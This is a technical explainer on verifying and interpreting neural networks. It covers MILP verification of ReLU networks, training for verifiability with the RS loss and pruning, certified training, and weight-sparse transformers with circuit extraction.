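Even if a demonstration succeeded, a bound proved for the fine-tuned network might not hold for the original, and there is no easy way to extend it. Proving that the two networks behave alike on every input would require bounding the effect of the weights that differ between them, including the noise that fine-tuning removed because it was too hard to bound. Comparing the networks on a sample of inputs is easy, but it gives no more assurance than an ordinary test.

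Gross's answer is to deploy the altered network. He told Filan that people who want proofs about a messy system "absolutely shouldn't" begin by committing to deploy it as is. He said they should fine-tune and simplify it, learn what they can from it, and then have an AI write a new version from scratch that follows the same principles and is easier to prove things about.

This answers the objection if the altered network is still good enough to use. That seems likely for Max-of-K, where the remainder does so little. Nobody knows how much capability a large language model would lose if its noise were removed, or how much of that apparent noise is part of some other circuit.

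Where the stakes are highest, Gross would usually have an AI write ordinary code for the task and prove things about the code, which is much easier than proving things about a neural network. Filan wasn't sure that this would always be possible. Aeroplanes still have pilots and airports still have controllers, and his impression is that people do these jobs better than a program that someone could verify. So the best system for a critical task might be large and messy. Gross thought that entirely plausible, and said that if AI systems become good enough at explaining why such a system behaves well, it may be possible to turn those explanations into proofs.

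## Training networks for automated verifiers

There is direct evidence that training can make proofs easier, but for a different kind of proof. Since 2018, researchers have trained image classifiers so that an automated verifier can prove properties of them faster, and have measured how long the proofs take and how many the verifier finishes.

Verifiers usually check local robustness. A network is robust on an image it classifies correctly if its answer stays the same under every combination of pixel changes in which no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε, called the radius. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a radius of 8/255 lets each pixel move by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

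An attack program can search for a harmful combination, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exists. Given enough time, an exact verifier either finds one or proves that there are none. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard, which means that every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Verifiers for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete, meaning that they never certify a false claim but fail to certify some true ones.

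### How a verifier encodes a ReLU network

One common approach encodes the network as a mixed-integer linear program, a problem of minimizing a linear expression under linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) describe the encoding in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*. For each ReLU with input a and output z, the verifier first computes bounds l ≤ a ≤ u. If l ≥ 0, the unit is always on and z = a. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and z = 0. In both cases the unit is stable, and the verifier can treat it as linear.

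If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is unstable. The verifier then adds a variable r, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

z ≥ a, z ≥ 0, z ≤ u·r, z ≤ a − l·(1 − r).

Setting r = 0 forces z to be zero, and r = 1 forces z to equal a. Once every r has a value, the remaining problem is a linear program, which is easy to solve. But each unstable unit doubles the number of ways to choose those values.

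Suppose a network has one input x, anywhere from −2 to 2, and two units, A = max(x, 0) and B = max(x + 1, 0). The right answer beats the wrong one by a margin of A − B + 1.25, and the verifier has to show that this is always positive. Both units are unstable, so there are four cases:

- Both are on (x ≥ 0), and the margin is exactly 0.25.
- A is off and B is on (x from −1 to 0), and the margin is 0.25 − x, which is at least 0.25.
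- Both are off (x ≤ −1), and the margin is 1.25.
- A is on and B is off, which is impossible because x would have to be both positive and below −1.

The margin is at least 0.25, so the network is robust. A third unstable unit would make eight cases, and a hundred unstable units would make about 10³⁰.

Solvers use branch and bound to try to avoid checking most of the cases. They first let every r take fractional values, which gives an easier problem whose minimum can't be higher than the true one. In the example, setting r = ½ for unit B allows B to be 1.5 at x = 0, where its real value is 1. The relaxed minimum is −0.25, which doesn't show whether the true minimum is positive. The solver then splits on B alone. The margin is at least 0.25 with B on and at least 1.25 with B off, so the proof is complete without splitting on A.

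If training had reduced B's weight on x from 1 to 0.4, the number entering B would range from 0.2 to 1.8, so B would always be on. The smallest margin would still be 0.25, and the relaxed program would prove this without any split. So shrinking a weight can remove cases even when it doesn't reach zero. A weight of exactly zero also removes a term from the equations, which makes every linear program smaller.

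### What each training step contributed

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, measured these effects one step at a time. They began with adversarial training, in which an attack program alters the training images and the network learns to classify the altered versions. Their main network was small, with two convolutional layers and one layer of 100 units. They then added four things:

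1. An L1 penalty adds the sum of the absolute values of the weights, times a small constant, to the loss. It pushes every weight towards zero with the same force, however small the weight already is. They used the largest constant that didn't hurt test accuracy.
2. Small-weight pruning sets every weight below 0.001 in size to zero.
3. ReLU pruning removes units that hardly ever switch. If fewer than 10 percent of training images turn a unit on, a constant zero replaces it. If fewer than 10 percent turn it off, it becomes linear.
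4. The ReLU-stability loss, or RS loss, penalises units that are unstable on the training images.

A count of unstable units is as poor a training target as a count of correct sequences, so Xiao and colleagues used a smooth substitute for each unit:

F(u, l) = −tanh(1 + u·l).

If u and l have the same sign, their product is positive and F is close to −1. If they have opposite signs, the product is negative and F rises towards +1. For unit B in the example, the original limits of −1 and 3 give F = 0.96, and the limits of 0.2 and 1.8 give −0.88.

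The limits come from interval arithmetic, which passes a range for each number through the network layer by layer. This is fast but treats the numbers as if they varied independently. Xiao and colleagues give the example of two units that compute x + 2 and 2 − x for x between 0 and 1. Their sum is always 4, but interval arithmetic puts it anywhere from 3 to 5. The Max-of-K proofs miss cancellations in much the same way. Xiao and colleagues' improved version multiplies layers together wherever a unit is certain to be on, which recovers some of the lost precision. Because of the remaining errors, the training loss penalises some stable units, but it still penalises every unstable one.

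These are the results on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, with a radius of 0.1:

| Training | Test accuracy | Proved robust | Average solve time | Unstable units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s | 1,518 |
| + L1 penalty | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22.0 s | 505 |
| + small-weight pruning | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 s | 503 |
| + ReLU pruning | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s | 278 |
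| + RS loss | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.5 s | 101 |

The first row isn't strictly comparable with the rest. Verifying that network was so slow that Xiao and colleagues tried only 100 images, with a limit of one hour each, while the other rows used 10,000 images and a two-minute limit. Even with the extra time, the verifier proved robustness on only 19 of the 100. The average times also depend heavily on the limit, because an unfinished attempt counts as the full two minutes. In the second row, the verifier timed out on about 14 percent of the images, which account for roughly 17 seconds of the 22-second average.

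Xiao and colleagues reported that the two steps aimed at sparsity, the L1 penalty and small-weight pruning, greatly improved verification without hurting test accuracy, although accuracy fell by 0.18 percentage points, or 18 images in 10,000. Zero weights may not explain the whole gain, because the L1 penalty also cut the number of unstable units by two thirds. Pruning is better evidence for the effect of zeros, because it nearly halved the solve time and raised the proved share by seven percentage points while leaving the number of unstable units almost unchanged.

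Adversarial training already encourages weight sparsity a little. In a purely linear network, an attacker can change an output by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights feeding it, so adversarial training amounts to an L1 penalty. The first row shows that this effect isn't enough on its own.

The RS loss then made verification 13 times faster. Weighting this loss more heavily made verification 65 times faster than with no RS loss, but lowered test accuracy by one percentage point.

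### Harder images and larger radii

Xiao and colleagues report results for each step separately only for MNIST at a radius of 0.1. In other settings, they compare a control network, which has the L1 penalty and both kinds of pruning, with one that also has the RS loss. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object.

| Setting | Test accuracy | Proved robust | Average solve time |
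|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.40% → 98.10% | 86.45% → 89.79% | 9.4 s → 1.1 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.75% → 97.33% | 77.99% → 80.68% | 11.8 s → 2.8 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.64% → 61.12% | 45.53% → 45.93% | 21.8 s → 13.5 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.69% → 40.45% | 7.09% → 20.27% | 82.9 s → 22.3 s |

In the last row, the RS loss nearly tripled the proved share, but it also lowered test accuracy by ten points and may have made the network less robust. The failures found by the verifier and the attack program set an upper limit on the truly robust share, which lies between 7 and 31 percent for the control network and between 20 and 23 percent for the network trained with the RS loss. Training for provability can reduce the robustness that people wanted to prove, and these figures can't rule out that it did so here. This problem did not occur on MNIST at 0.1, where the truly robust share is between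 92 and 94 percent for the control and just over 94 percent for the RS network.

A larger network was also harder to verify. On MNIST at 0.3, with the RS loss, it withstood the attack slightly more often than the small one (93.3 against 92.1 percent), but the verifier could prove robustness on only 59.6 percent of images, compared with 80.7 percent for the small one. This may be partly because the larger network needed so much memory in training that Xiao and colleagues had to use the looser form of interval arithmetic.

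### Sparse networks for power grids

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis used weight sparsity for the same purpose in networks that classify whether a power grid is secure, meaning that it would stay within its limits if a line failed. They repeatedly set the smallest weights to zero and retrained the networks until 80 percent of the weights were zero.

For a test grid with 9 buses (connection points), the network had three layers of 50 units. Pruning lowered its test accuracy from 98.3 to 97.8 percent and reduced the average time to verify a region around an operating point from 5.5 seconds to 0.3. For one property that covered a much larger region, the time fell from 473 seconds to 2.1. For a grid with 162 buses, the network had four layers of 100 units. The solver found no answer for the dense version within 50 minutes but took 22 seconds on the pruned version, which was also more accurate on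 the test set (99.7 against 99.3 percent).

In this field, a conventional solver can compute the correct answer for comparison, which is rarely possible with photographs. The comparison is useful because a proof establishes what a network does, even if the network is wrong. On the small grid, the verifier measured exactly how far all the inputs could rise from zero before the network stopped classifying the grid as safe. The dense network slightly understated the safe region. The pruned network slightly overstated it, which is more dangerous because it means classifying some unsafe conditions as safe.

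### Putting the bound in the loss

The RS loss encourages a property that helps a verifier after training, whereas certified training computes a bound on the network's worst-case behaviour during training and includes it in the loss. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reviews the main methods, which use a form of interval arithmetic called interval bound propagation (IBP). For each training image, the program passes the full range of allowed pixel values through the network to compute a lower bound on the correct answer's margin over each wrong answer. It then calculates the loss from these bounds. Training therefore reduces an upper bound on the true worst-case loss.

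The two-unit example shows how this can restrict a network more than necessary. Interval arithmetic uses only the bounds A ≥ 0 and B ≤ 3, so its lower bound on the margin is −1.75. The true minimum is 0.25, so an exact verifier would accept the original network. If training may change only B's weight on x, that weight must fall from 1 to below 0.125 before interval arithmetic can prove that the margin is positive, and B then barely responds to x.

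Developers soften this in several ways. The original IBP method starts with the ordinary loss and shifts gradually to the worst-case one while the radius grows. A later method, MTL-IBP, minimises

α · (worst-case bound) + (1 − α) · (loss on an attacked image),

and α sets the balance between provability and accuracy. Another, SABR, passes only a small box around an attacked image through the network. Its loss is no longer a true upper bound, but this doesn't invalidate the final guarantee, because a separate verifier checks the finished network over the whole range.

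Kaulen and colleagues find it perhaps surprising that such loose bounds give the best results. They also say that certified networks generally do far worse than conventional ones on unaltered images. Conventional classifiers have long exceeded 90 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report figures for current certified networks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Xiao and colleagues include an early certified network by Mirman and colleagues for comparison.

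| CIFAR-10 network | Radius | Test accuracy | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, 2018 | 2/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% |
| Ladner and colleagues, 2026 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2018 | 8/255 | 40.5% | 20.3% |
| Mirman and colleagues, 2018 | 7.65/255 | 54.2% | 35.2% |
| Ladner and colleagues, 2026 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

Eight years of work have brought a large improvement at the small radius but almost none at the large one. The early result used a slightly smaller radius and only 500 images, but Kaulen and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a much more careful comparison that searched for the best settings of each method. They found that the oldest methods were still among the best at 8/255.

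Even these numbers are probably too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose training settings using results on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings using separate images instead, every method did worse.

Verification is still slow after certified training. Ladner and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, on 60,000 test cases from six certified networks, and about 5 percent exceeded the limit of 1,000 seconds per case. A wider version of the 2/255 network had higher test accuracy (85.4 percent) but a smaller share of cases proved (60.3 percent), and 14 percent of its cases timed out. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying networks from a single method in one setting. They argue that the field should aim for networks that take little compute to verify, and stop using ever longer time limits to prove a few more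 cases.

### Later work on stability and pruning

One weakness of the RS loss is that it depends on limits calculated for a particular radius. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that doesn't calculate limits. For each training image, the method searches for an altered copy that changes the network's internal activity as much as possible, and penalises the difference. Liu, Zhao and colleagues used it to train an MNIST network with 1.9 million weights, which they verified with α,β-CROWN at a radius of 0.2. The verifier proved 46.3 percent of cases, compared with 1.5 percent for the same network trained with the RS loss. With both methods together, it proved 88.5 percent, and test accuracy was half a point lower than with the RS loss alone.

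The comparison may be unfair to the older method. Liu and colleagues could prove only 3.9 percent of cases after RS training on a network of 170,000 weights at a radius of 0.3, whereas Xiao and colleagues had proved 80.7 percent on their small network in 2018. Xiao and colleagues also used an L1 penalty, two kinds of pruning and a carefully chosen weight on the RS loss. The strong results from combining methods also suggest that no single method is enough.

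Liu and colleagues describe two pruning methods. HYDRA considers robustness to attack when choosing which weights to remove, while a 2024 method by Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar uses mixed-integer programming to make a finished network sparser. The second method requires a lot of computation and may not scale to large networks. Another approach makes unstable units linear, and a fourth shifts their biases until they are stable. The L1 penalty has also become routine. Kaulen and colleagues include it in their search because it has proved beneficial in certified training, but they tune it together with many other settings, so its separate contribution is hard to see.

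The best evidence that instability itself causes difficulty comes from a tool called Relusplitter, which supplied test problems for the 2026 competition. It rewrites a network so that the new version computes the same function but has more unstable units, and the property becomes harder to verify. It's easy to see that this is possible. For any number c,

a = c + max(a − c, 0) − max(c − a, 0),

so two units and a constant can replace one unit that is always on. If c lies within the range of a, both new units are unstable. Two networks can therefore behave identically on every input and still differ in how much work a proof takes. This supports the basic idea of training for verifiability, since it means that at least some of the difficulty comes from how a network happens to be built and not from what it does.

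The earlier stability methods, like noise suppression, alter the network, so the proof applies only to the altered version. The method in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) leaves the weights unchanged and looks for units that become stable during the verifier's search, once earlier splits have narrowed the range of inputs. This helps verify existing networks, but it can only use the stability they already have.

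### How far the lesson reaches

A proved share of 66 percent means that the verifier succeeded for 66 percent of a set of test images, each with a tiny neighbourhood around it. This result does not cover other images, whereas a compact proof for a Max-of-K model bounds accuracy over the whole input distribution.

Verifiers can prove broader properties when a network has few inputs. In one long-standing competition problem, the networks advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, and each has five inputs and 300 units. In another, the verifier must determine whether a safety condition for a control system holds everywhere in a bounded space of two to six dimensions. The power-grid networks had 4 inputs in the 9-bus case and 17 in the first 162-bus case, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

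Networks for photographs are also still small. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses a seven-layer convolutional network, in line with other recent work. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) extends certified training to variational autoencoders, a type of generative model, and finds the usual tradeoff of much better guarantees but somewhat worse ordinary performance.

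With language models, it is also difficult to specify the allowed inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that a claim about every allowed input is tractable only when a compact rule, such as a formal grammar, describes those inputs, and that a length limit alone isn't enough. The competition includes a language problem, about whether a classifier recognises questions such as whether the user is talking to a machine. But the verifier checks only a small network with 128 hidden units, whose input is a summary vector from a separate language model, so the proofs don't cover the language model itself. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gets closer by proving bounds on attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights. These bounds hold for small neighbourhoods of a few sample inputs and are still far from a bound on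 what the model writes.

Part of the problem is that softmax and many modern activation functions used in transformers are curved, so unlike ReLUs, they can't be split into exactly linear cases. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) extends the idea of stability to these functions by approximating each curve with straight pieces and calling a unit unstable if its range covers more than one piece. Fewer weights should still mean less to calculate, but no one has shown speed-ups for a transformer close to those Xiao and colleagues measured.

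The proofs also depend on the software being correct. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN gave one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a required counterexample, and the fourth-place tool gave 94. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to produce proofs that another program can check.

These verifiers, like brute force on Max-of-4, don't require anyone to understand the network. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis say that pruning makes a network more interpretable because only the strongest connections remain, but they didn't test whether a person could explain the pruned network. The measured gains come from shorter equations and fewer unstable units, which a network can have even if no one can understand it.

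## How a transformer is trained with almost all weights at zero

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis set 80 percent of a network's weights to zero to reduce solver time. Researchers at OpenAI have set up to 99.9 percent to zero in small language models, so that people can trace the remaining connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which enforces the zeros during training rather than after it.

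### One training step

The model has much the same design as GPT-2 and learns to predict the next token in Python code. Each training step has four parts:

1. Run the model on a batch of code and compute the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. This includes the weights that are currently zero.
2. Update every weight with AdamW, a standard optimiser.
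3. In each weight matrix, keep the k entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
4. Lower k a little, until it reaches its target.

At the start, k is the full size of the matrix, so the model begins dense. Training then gradually reduces k, which is called annealing. At any point, every matrix has the same share of nonzero entries.

For each weight w, AdamW keeps two running averages, known as moments: m is the average of the gradient, and v is the average of its square. It changes the weight by

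−η · (m / (√v + ε) + λ·w),

where η is the learning rate, ε is a constant, and λ·w is a weight decay term that pulls every weight slightly towards zero.

Here is one update on a small matrix with k = 3. Each row holds one neuron's input weights from three residual channels, each a single entry of the residual stream vector.

| | Before the step | After AdamW | After zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.90, 0, 0 | 0.85, 0.02, −0.01 | 0.85, 0, 0 |
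| Neuron 2 | 0, −0.50, 0 | 0.15, −0.47, 0.03 | 0.15, −0.47, 0 |
| Neuron 3 | 0, 0, 0.12 | −0.04, 0.01, 0.10 | 0, 0, 0 |

The three largest entries after the update are 0.85, −0.47 and 0.15. Neuron 2 gains a connection to the first channel, where its weight used to be zero. Neuron 3 loses its only connection, although the update barely changed that weight.

A zeroed weight can return because its gradient is the activation entering the connection times the error signal at the other end, and both can be large while the weight is zero. However, the weight has to return in a single step. The −0.04 in the last row is reset to zero and starts from there at the next step, so small changes never add up in the weight itself.

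Gradients on a zeroed weight still accumulate in m, the optimizer's running average of gradients. With the paper's settings, if the gradient goes from zero to a constant value, m reaches 10 percent of that value after one step and 65 percent after ten. A connection that would consistently help therefore gets larger and larger steps, and one of them may make its weight larger in magnitude than the smallest weight that was kept.

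So it matters that the gradients and moments stay dense. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues tried storing only the most important moments, and training always suffered. But training seems to work with an approximate selection of the largest weights, provided that the selection is exact in the last few steps. One fast approximation caused problems because it sorted the entries into groups that lined up with the rows of the matrix, which imposed a pattern on the weights that were kept.

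ε is also set to 0.1 instead of the usual 0.00000001. With a tiny ε, a weight with a small but steady gradient changes about as much as one with a large gradient. With ε at 0.1, small gradients produce small steps, which should make it harder for a nearly useless connection to become nonzero again.

### The settings

Most of the models have eight layers, 2,048 residual channels, a context of 256 tokens and a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base generated the training data, which consists of 10 billion tokens of simple, repetitive Python and 25 billion tokens closer to ordinary code. In the main comparison of model sizes, the number of nonzero weights (L0) ranges from 0.9 million to 14.8 million. About one weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models.

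The limit covers embeddings and biases as well as the attention and MLP layers, so a model can be widened without adding nonzero weights. If the embeddings were dense, each extra channel would add 2,048 nonzero weights, one for each token in the vocabulary.

Gao and colleagues also impose mild activation sparsity. At several points in each layer, they keep only the quarter of activations with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. They found that adding some activation sparsity to weight sparsity helps, but too much worsens the trade-off between capability and interpretability.

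The sparse models rescale the residual stream before each layer with RMSNorm so that zeros stay zero. RMSNorm only divides the vector by its overall size. GPT-2 instead uses LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average and so turns zeros into other numbers.

Almost all the model's weights are zero except in a bigram table, which is deliberately dense. The table has an entry for every pair of tokens and adjusts the score of each possible next token according to the current token alone. With a vocabulary of 2,048, it has about 4.2 million entries, more than four times the 0.9 million nonzero weights in the smallest setting. Each entry is easy to interpret because it concerns only how often one token follows another. Without the table, the sparse weights would have to memorise these pairs.

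### Keeping the training stable

Gao and colleagues varied many of their choices one at a time. The table lists the choices for which they report a clear finding or impression.

| Choice | Alternatives tried | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the learning rate gradually over the first 1% of training | No gradual rise; 5%; 10% | Critical at high learning rates; a longer rise is slightly better |
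| Limit the root-mean-square of the gradient to 1 | No limit | Essential for stability |
| Anneal over the first 50% of training | No annealing; 20%; 80% | Annealing helps; 80% is better for the largest, sparsest models |
| Multiply the learning rate by 1/√L0 | Ordinary schedule | Annealing gives no benefit without it |
| Keep at least 4 nonzero weights per neuron | 1; 2; no minimum | The minimum raises the loss; effect on interpretability unclear |
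| Include a bigram table | No table | The table lowers the loss |
| Leave out positional embeddings | Include them | Little effect on loss |
| Use attention heads of size 16 | 32; 64 | Small heads seem to have clearer meanings |

They also varied AdamW's weight decay, its ε and the constants that set how quickly its averages change. Some models also have an attention sink in each head, a learned term that lets the head attend to nothing. The sinks made the attention circuits cleaner and hardly affected the loss.

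The learning rate is multiplied by 1/√L0 because sparser models need a higher learning rate. As a model goes from fully dense to one nonzero weight in 1,000, this factor grows about 32-fold (√1,000). An ordinary schedule rises briefly and then declines. With the added factor, the learning rate rises for as long as weights are being removed and falls once L0 reaches its target. The paper calls this the sharkfin schedule, after the shape of its graph.

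It's less clear that annealing has to be slow. Gao and colleagues say that annealing over a large part of training helps substantially, but they also got a similar final loss from schedules that drop quickly in the first few steps. A bug in their code also suggests that fast annealing can work, because it made the embeddings, unembedding and biases go from dense to sparse within relatively few steps in the middle of training. Fixing it seemed to make the models very slightly worse, so they left it in.

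The plots behind these comparisons show only the loss, on models 256 to 1,024 channels wide, while most of the paper's experiments use models 2,048 channels wide. The remarks about interpretability are partly anecdotal, and the settings differed somewhat between experiments. Loss is also an imperfect guide to interpretability, because training on more tokens lowers the loss but generally makes the circuits for individual tasks larger.

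### Dead neurons

Neuron 3 in the small matrix has no incoming connections left, so its activation no longer depends on the input. If its bias and all its outgoing weights are zero too, the neuron is dead, meaning it can't recover. The outgoing weights get no gradient because the neuron's activation is zero, and the incoming weights get none because no error signal reaches the neuron.

To make this less likely, Gao and colleagues never zero an entry if that would leave a neuron or attention channel with fewer than four nonzero weights. In the example, even a minimum of one would have kept the 0.10 from being zeroed.

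The minimum of four connections per neuron raises the loss, perhaps partly because connections are so scarce, and the researchers aren't sure they would use it again. With 2,048 channels and one weight in 1,000 nonzero, the average neuron has only about two incoming and two outgoing connections, so the minimum takes up much of the total. The rule may also keep irrelevant neurons alive, which would make a randomly chosen neuron look less interpretable.

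Many neurons die anyway, which makes training less efficient. The paper lists better ways of restarting them among possible improvements. Neurons also die when training makes activations sparse instead of weights. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) adds an L1 penalty on activations and counts a neuron as dead if it stays at zero for a whole training step of about a million tokens. At that paper's recommended setting, more than 30 percent of neurons are dead.

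### Why few connections should untangle a model

Suppose three neurons write a concept to the residual stream and five others read it. The concept needs eight nonzero weights if it occupies one channel and eighty if it is spread over ten. A dense model already has those weights, so spreading the concept adds none. Under a fixed L0, which limits the number of nonzero weights, the extra seventy-two can't be used to learn something else.

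Superposition becomes harder for the same reason. A neuron needs a weight for every channel to read one of many overlapping directions, but a neuron with four connections can read only four channels.

The limit on nonzero weights also encourages concepts to line up with individual channels. In a dense transformer, one can rotate the residual stream and adjust the matrices to match while hardly changing the output, so no set of axes is special. Rotating a sparse model would fill its matrices with nonzero entries, exceeding the limit. Removing the smallest weights from a finished network can damage a pattern spread over a whole matrix, but a model trained under the limit can learn to put the pattern in a few entries.

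Leo Gao, the paper's lead author, describes a further advantage in a short note, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. If the neurons and channels are the features, each connection between features is a weight, and because almost all weights are zero, most pairs of features are certain to be unconnected and there are no interference weights. A proof also has fewer small residual terms to bound.

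A wider model with the same L0 should be even easier to interpret, because it has more channels for representing separate concepts and fewer nonzero weights per neuron. It can also compute anything the narrower model could.

Gao and colleagues found that sparser weights led to sparser activity in the residual stream, as measured by kurtosis, which is high when most values are close to zero and a few are very large. The sparse models' circuits for simple tasks were also much smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss.

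### What a small L0 doesn't guarantee

A model can have few connections and still be hard to understand. The zeroing rule keeps k entries in every matrix even if fewer would do, so some of the remaining weights may have no function. The rule also selects weights by size, which is only a rough guide to importance. A weight of 0.1 on an activation of 50 has more effect than a weight of 1 on an activation of 2.

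A neuron with four inputs doesn't necessarily represent a single concept, since those inputs may have little to do with each other. In the more complex tasks, Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread across several neurons or channels that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. They suggest that a small amount of superposition may be fundamentally useful to a model, or that their models are still too narrow. The strength of some activations also carries information, so knowing when a neuron is active doesn't fully explain it.

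The number of paths into a unit also multiplies with depth. If every unit has four inputs, 4⁸ = 65,536 paths lead into a unit from eight steps back. The whole computation might therefore be hard to inspect even though each step is easy. The limit on L0 makes small circuits possible, but researchers still have to find them and check that they are faithful.

### Other ways to get zeros

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists several methods of making models interpretable by design, including weight-sparse training and methods that make features or attention sparse. Most techniques for setting a network's weights to zero are older and had other purposes.

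L1 penalties became popular in statistics with Robert Tibshirani's lasso method of 1996. They shrink useful weights too, and they control the number of zeros only indirectly. Xiao and colleagues added a pruning step to their L1 penalty. The OpenAI method sets the number of zeros in advance and doesn't shrink the remaining nonzero weights, apart from ordinary weight decay.

In 2018, Louizos, Welling and Kingma proposed a more direct way to penalise L0, which puts a random gate on each weight and penalises the expected number of open gates. Gao and colleagues tested it on a small language task. The penalty often closed every gate, which ended learning, so they stopped it from pushing beyond a set level. They also changed how the weights were initialised. Even then, the loss was slightly higher than with their own method at every level of sparsity.

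Weight pruning after training dates back at least to *Optimal Brain Damage*, a 1990 paper by LeCun, Denker and Solla that used second derivatives to estimate how much the loss would rise if a weight were removed. A pruned network's structure was learned while the network was dense, and retraining can only partly change it. But starting from a trained model can preserve its capability. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) makes a trained transformer's attention connections sparse, rather than its weights, and keeps the original pretraining loss. The paper leaves open whether sparsity from the start of training would produce simpler circuits.

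"Sparse" has another meaning in mixture-of-experts models, which took their modern form in a 2017 paper by Shazeer and colleagues. These models are called sparse because they run only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts, on each token. Nearly all their weights are nonzero, so they are dense in the sense used here. The two kinds of sparsity are compatible, and Gao and colleagues would like to see experts with sparse weights.

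The OpenAI method most closely resembles earlier methods that keep a network sparse while it trains, which Mocanu and colleagues helped establish in 2018, mainly for efficiency. RigL, by Evci and colleagues, repeatedly drops small weights and adds new connections where the gradient is large. Gao and colleagues, who developed the OpenAI method, call RigL similar to theirs except for a slightly different rule for dropping weights. Top-KAST, by Jayakumar and colleagues, keeps a full set of dense weights in the background, so weights outside the active set keep their values, whereas the OpenAI method resets them to zero. The idea of annealing from a dense model comes from a 2017 paper by Zhu and Gupta. The OpenAI method differs from this earlier work mostly in its purpose and its extreme sparsity, which would make little sense if the aim were efficiency.

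### Later versions of the recipe

Drori (2026) reimplemented the method in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* and reports that training runs about three times faster than with OpenAI's published code. The new code can also train on several GPUs at once. Drori trained two-layer models on 2 billion tokens of SimpleStories, a collection of short stories in plain English. In the three sparse models, one weight in 64 is nonzero at a width of 1,024 channels, one in 200 at 3,072, and one in 500 at 4,096. Drori trained these alongside a dense model, with learned maps between sparse and dense, but expects sparse models trained alone to give essentially the same results.

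Two changes to the training each lowered the loss slightly. Drori applies activation sparsity to the residual stream itself, keeping a quarter of the values at each point. The original method limits only what each layer reads from the stream and writes to it.

The other change is an exponential annealing schedule, which removes the same fraction of the remaining weights at every step. With a target of one nonzero weight in 1,000, the original linear schedule leaves half of the weights nonzero a quarter of the way through training and a tenth nonzero 45 percent of the way through, so most of the move to extreme sparsity happens just before the halfway point. With the same target, the exponential schedule would leave about 3 percent nonzero after a quarter of training, which gives the model much more time to adapt to having few connections.

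asher577, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, released *no_topk*, a two-layer model with 1 percent of its weights nonzero and no activation sparsity. The model card gives no results, but comparing the model with Drori's could help separate the effects of weight and activation sparsity. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) uses both OpenAI's and Drori's models to examine whether each nonzero weight has its own explanation, without first choosing a behaviour to study.

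## Extracting and reading circuits in weight-sparse models

Even the sparsest of OpenAI's models have close to a million nonzero weights, too many to read one by one. Gao and colleagues therefore start from a behaviour, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and search for the smallest set of parts that can still produce it. This search, called circuit pruning, leaves the model unchanged, unlike the weight pruning that made networks faster to verify.

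### Twenty tasks with two possible answers

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks by hand. In each one, the model sees a piece of Python code and has to choose between two continuations. The prompts come in pairs with opposite answers. Four of the tasks are:

- close a string with `")` if it began with `("`, and with `')` if it began with `('`;
- continue a loop with `in` if it is a `for` loop, and with a colon if it is a `while` loop;
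- follow a variable's name with `.add` if the variable began as a set, and with `+=` if it began as an empty string;
- open a file for reading or for writing, depending on the file's name.

A model that gave each of two answers a probability of 50 percent would have a task loss of 0.69. Gao and colleagues usually target a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent.

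### Finding the smallest circuit

Circuits in weight-sparse models consist of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron; a query, key or value channel in an attention head; or a residual channel at the point where a layer reads from it or writes to it. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. The simplest MLP circuit, in which one neuron reads from one channel and writes to one channel, has three nodes and two edges.

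Every node gets a mask, an on-off switch controlled by a learned number τ between −1 and 1. If τ is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise the program mean-ablates it, replacing its activation with the average over the training data. The mask is the same for every prompt and every position in the prompt, so a circuit can't use different nodes for different examples.

The search then trains the masks while the model's weights stay fixed:

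1. Run the masked model on 64 pairs of prompts and compute the task loss.
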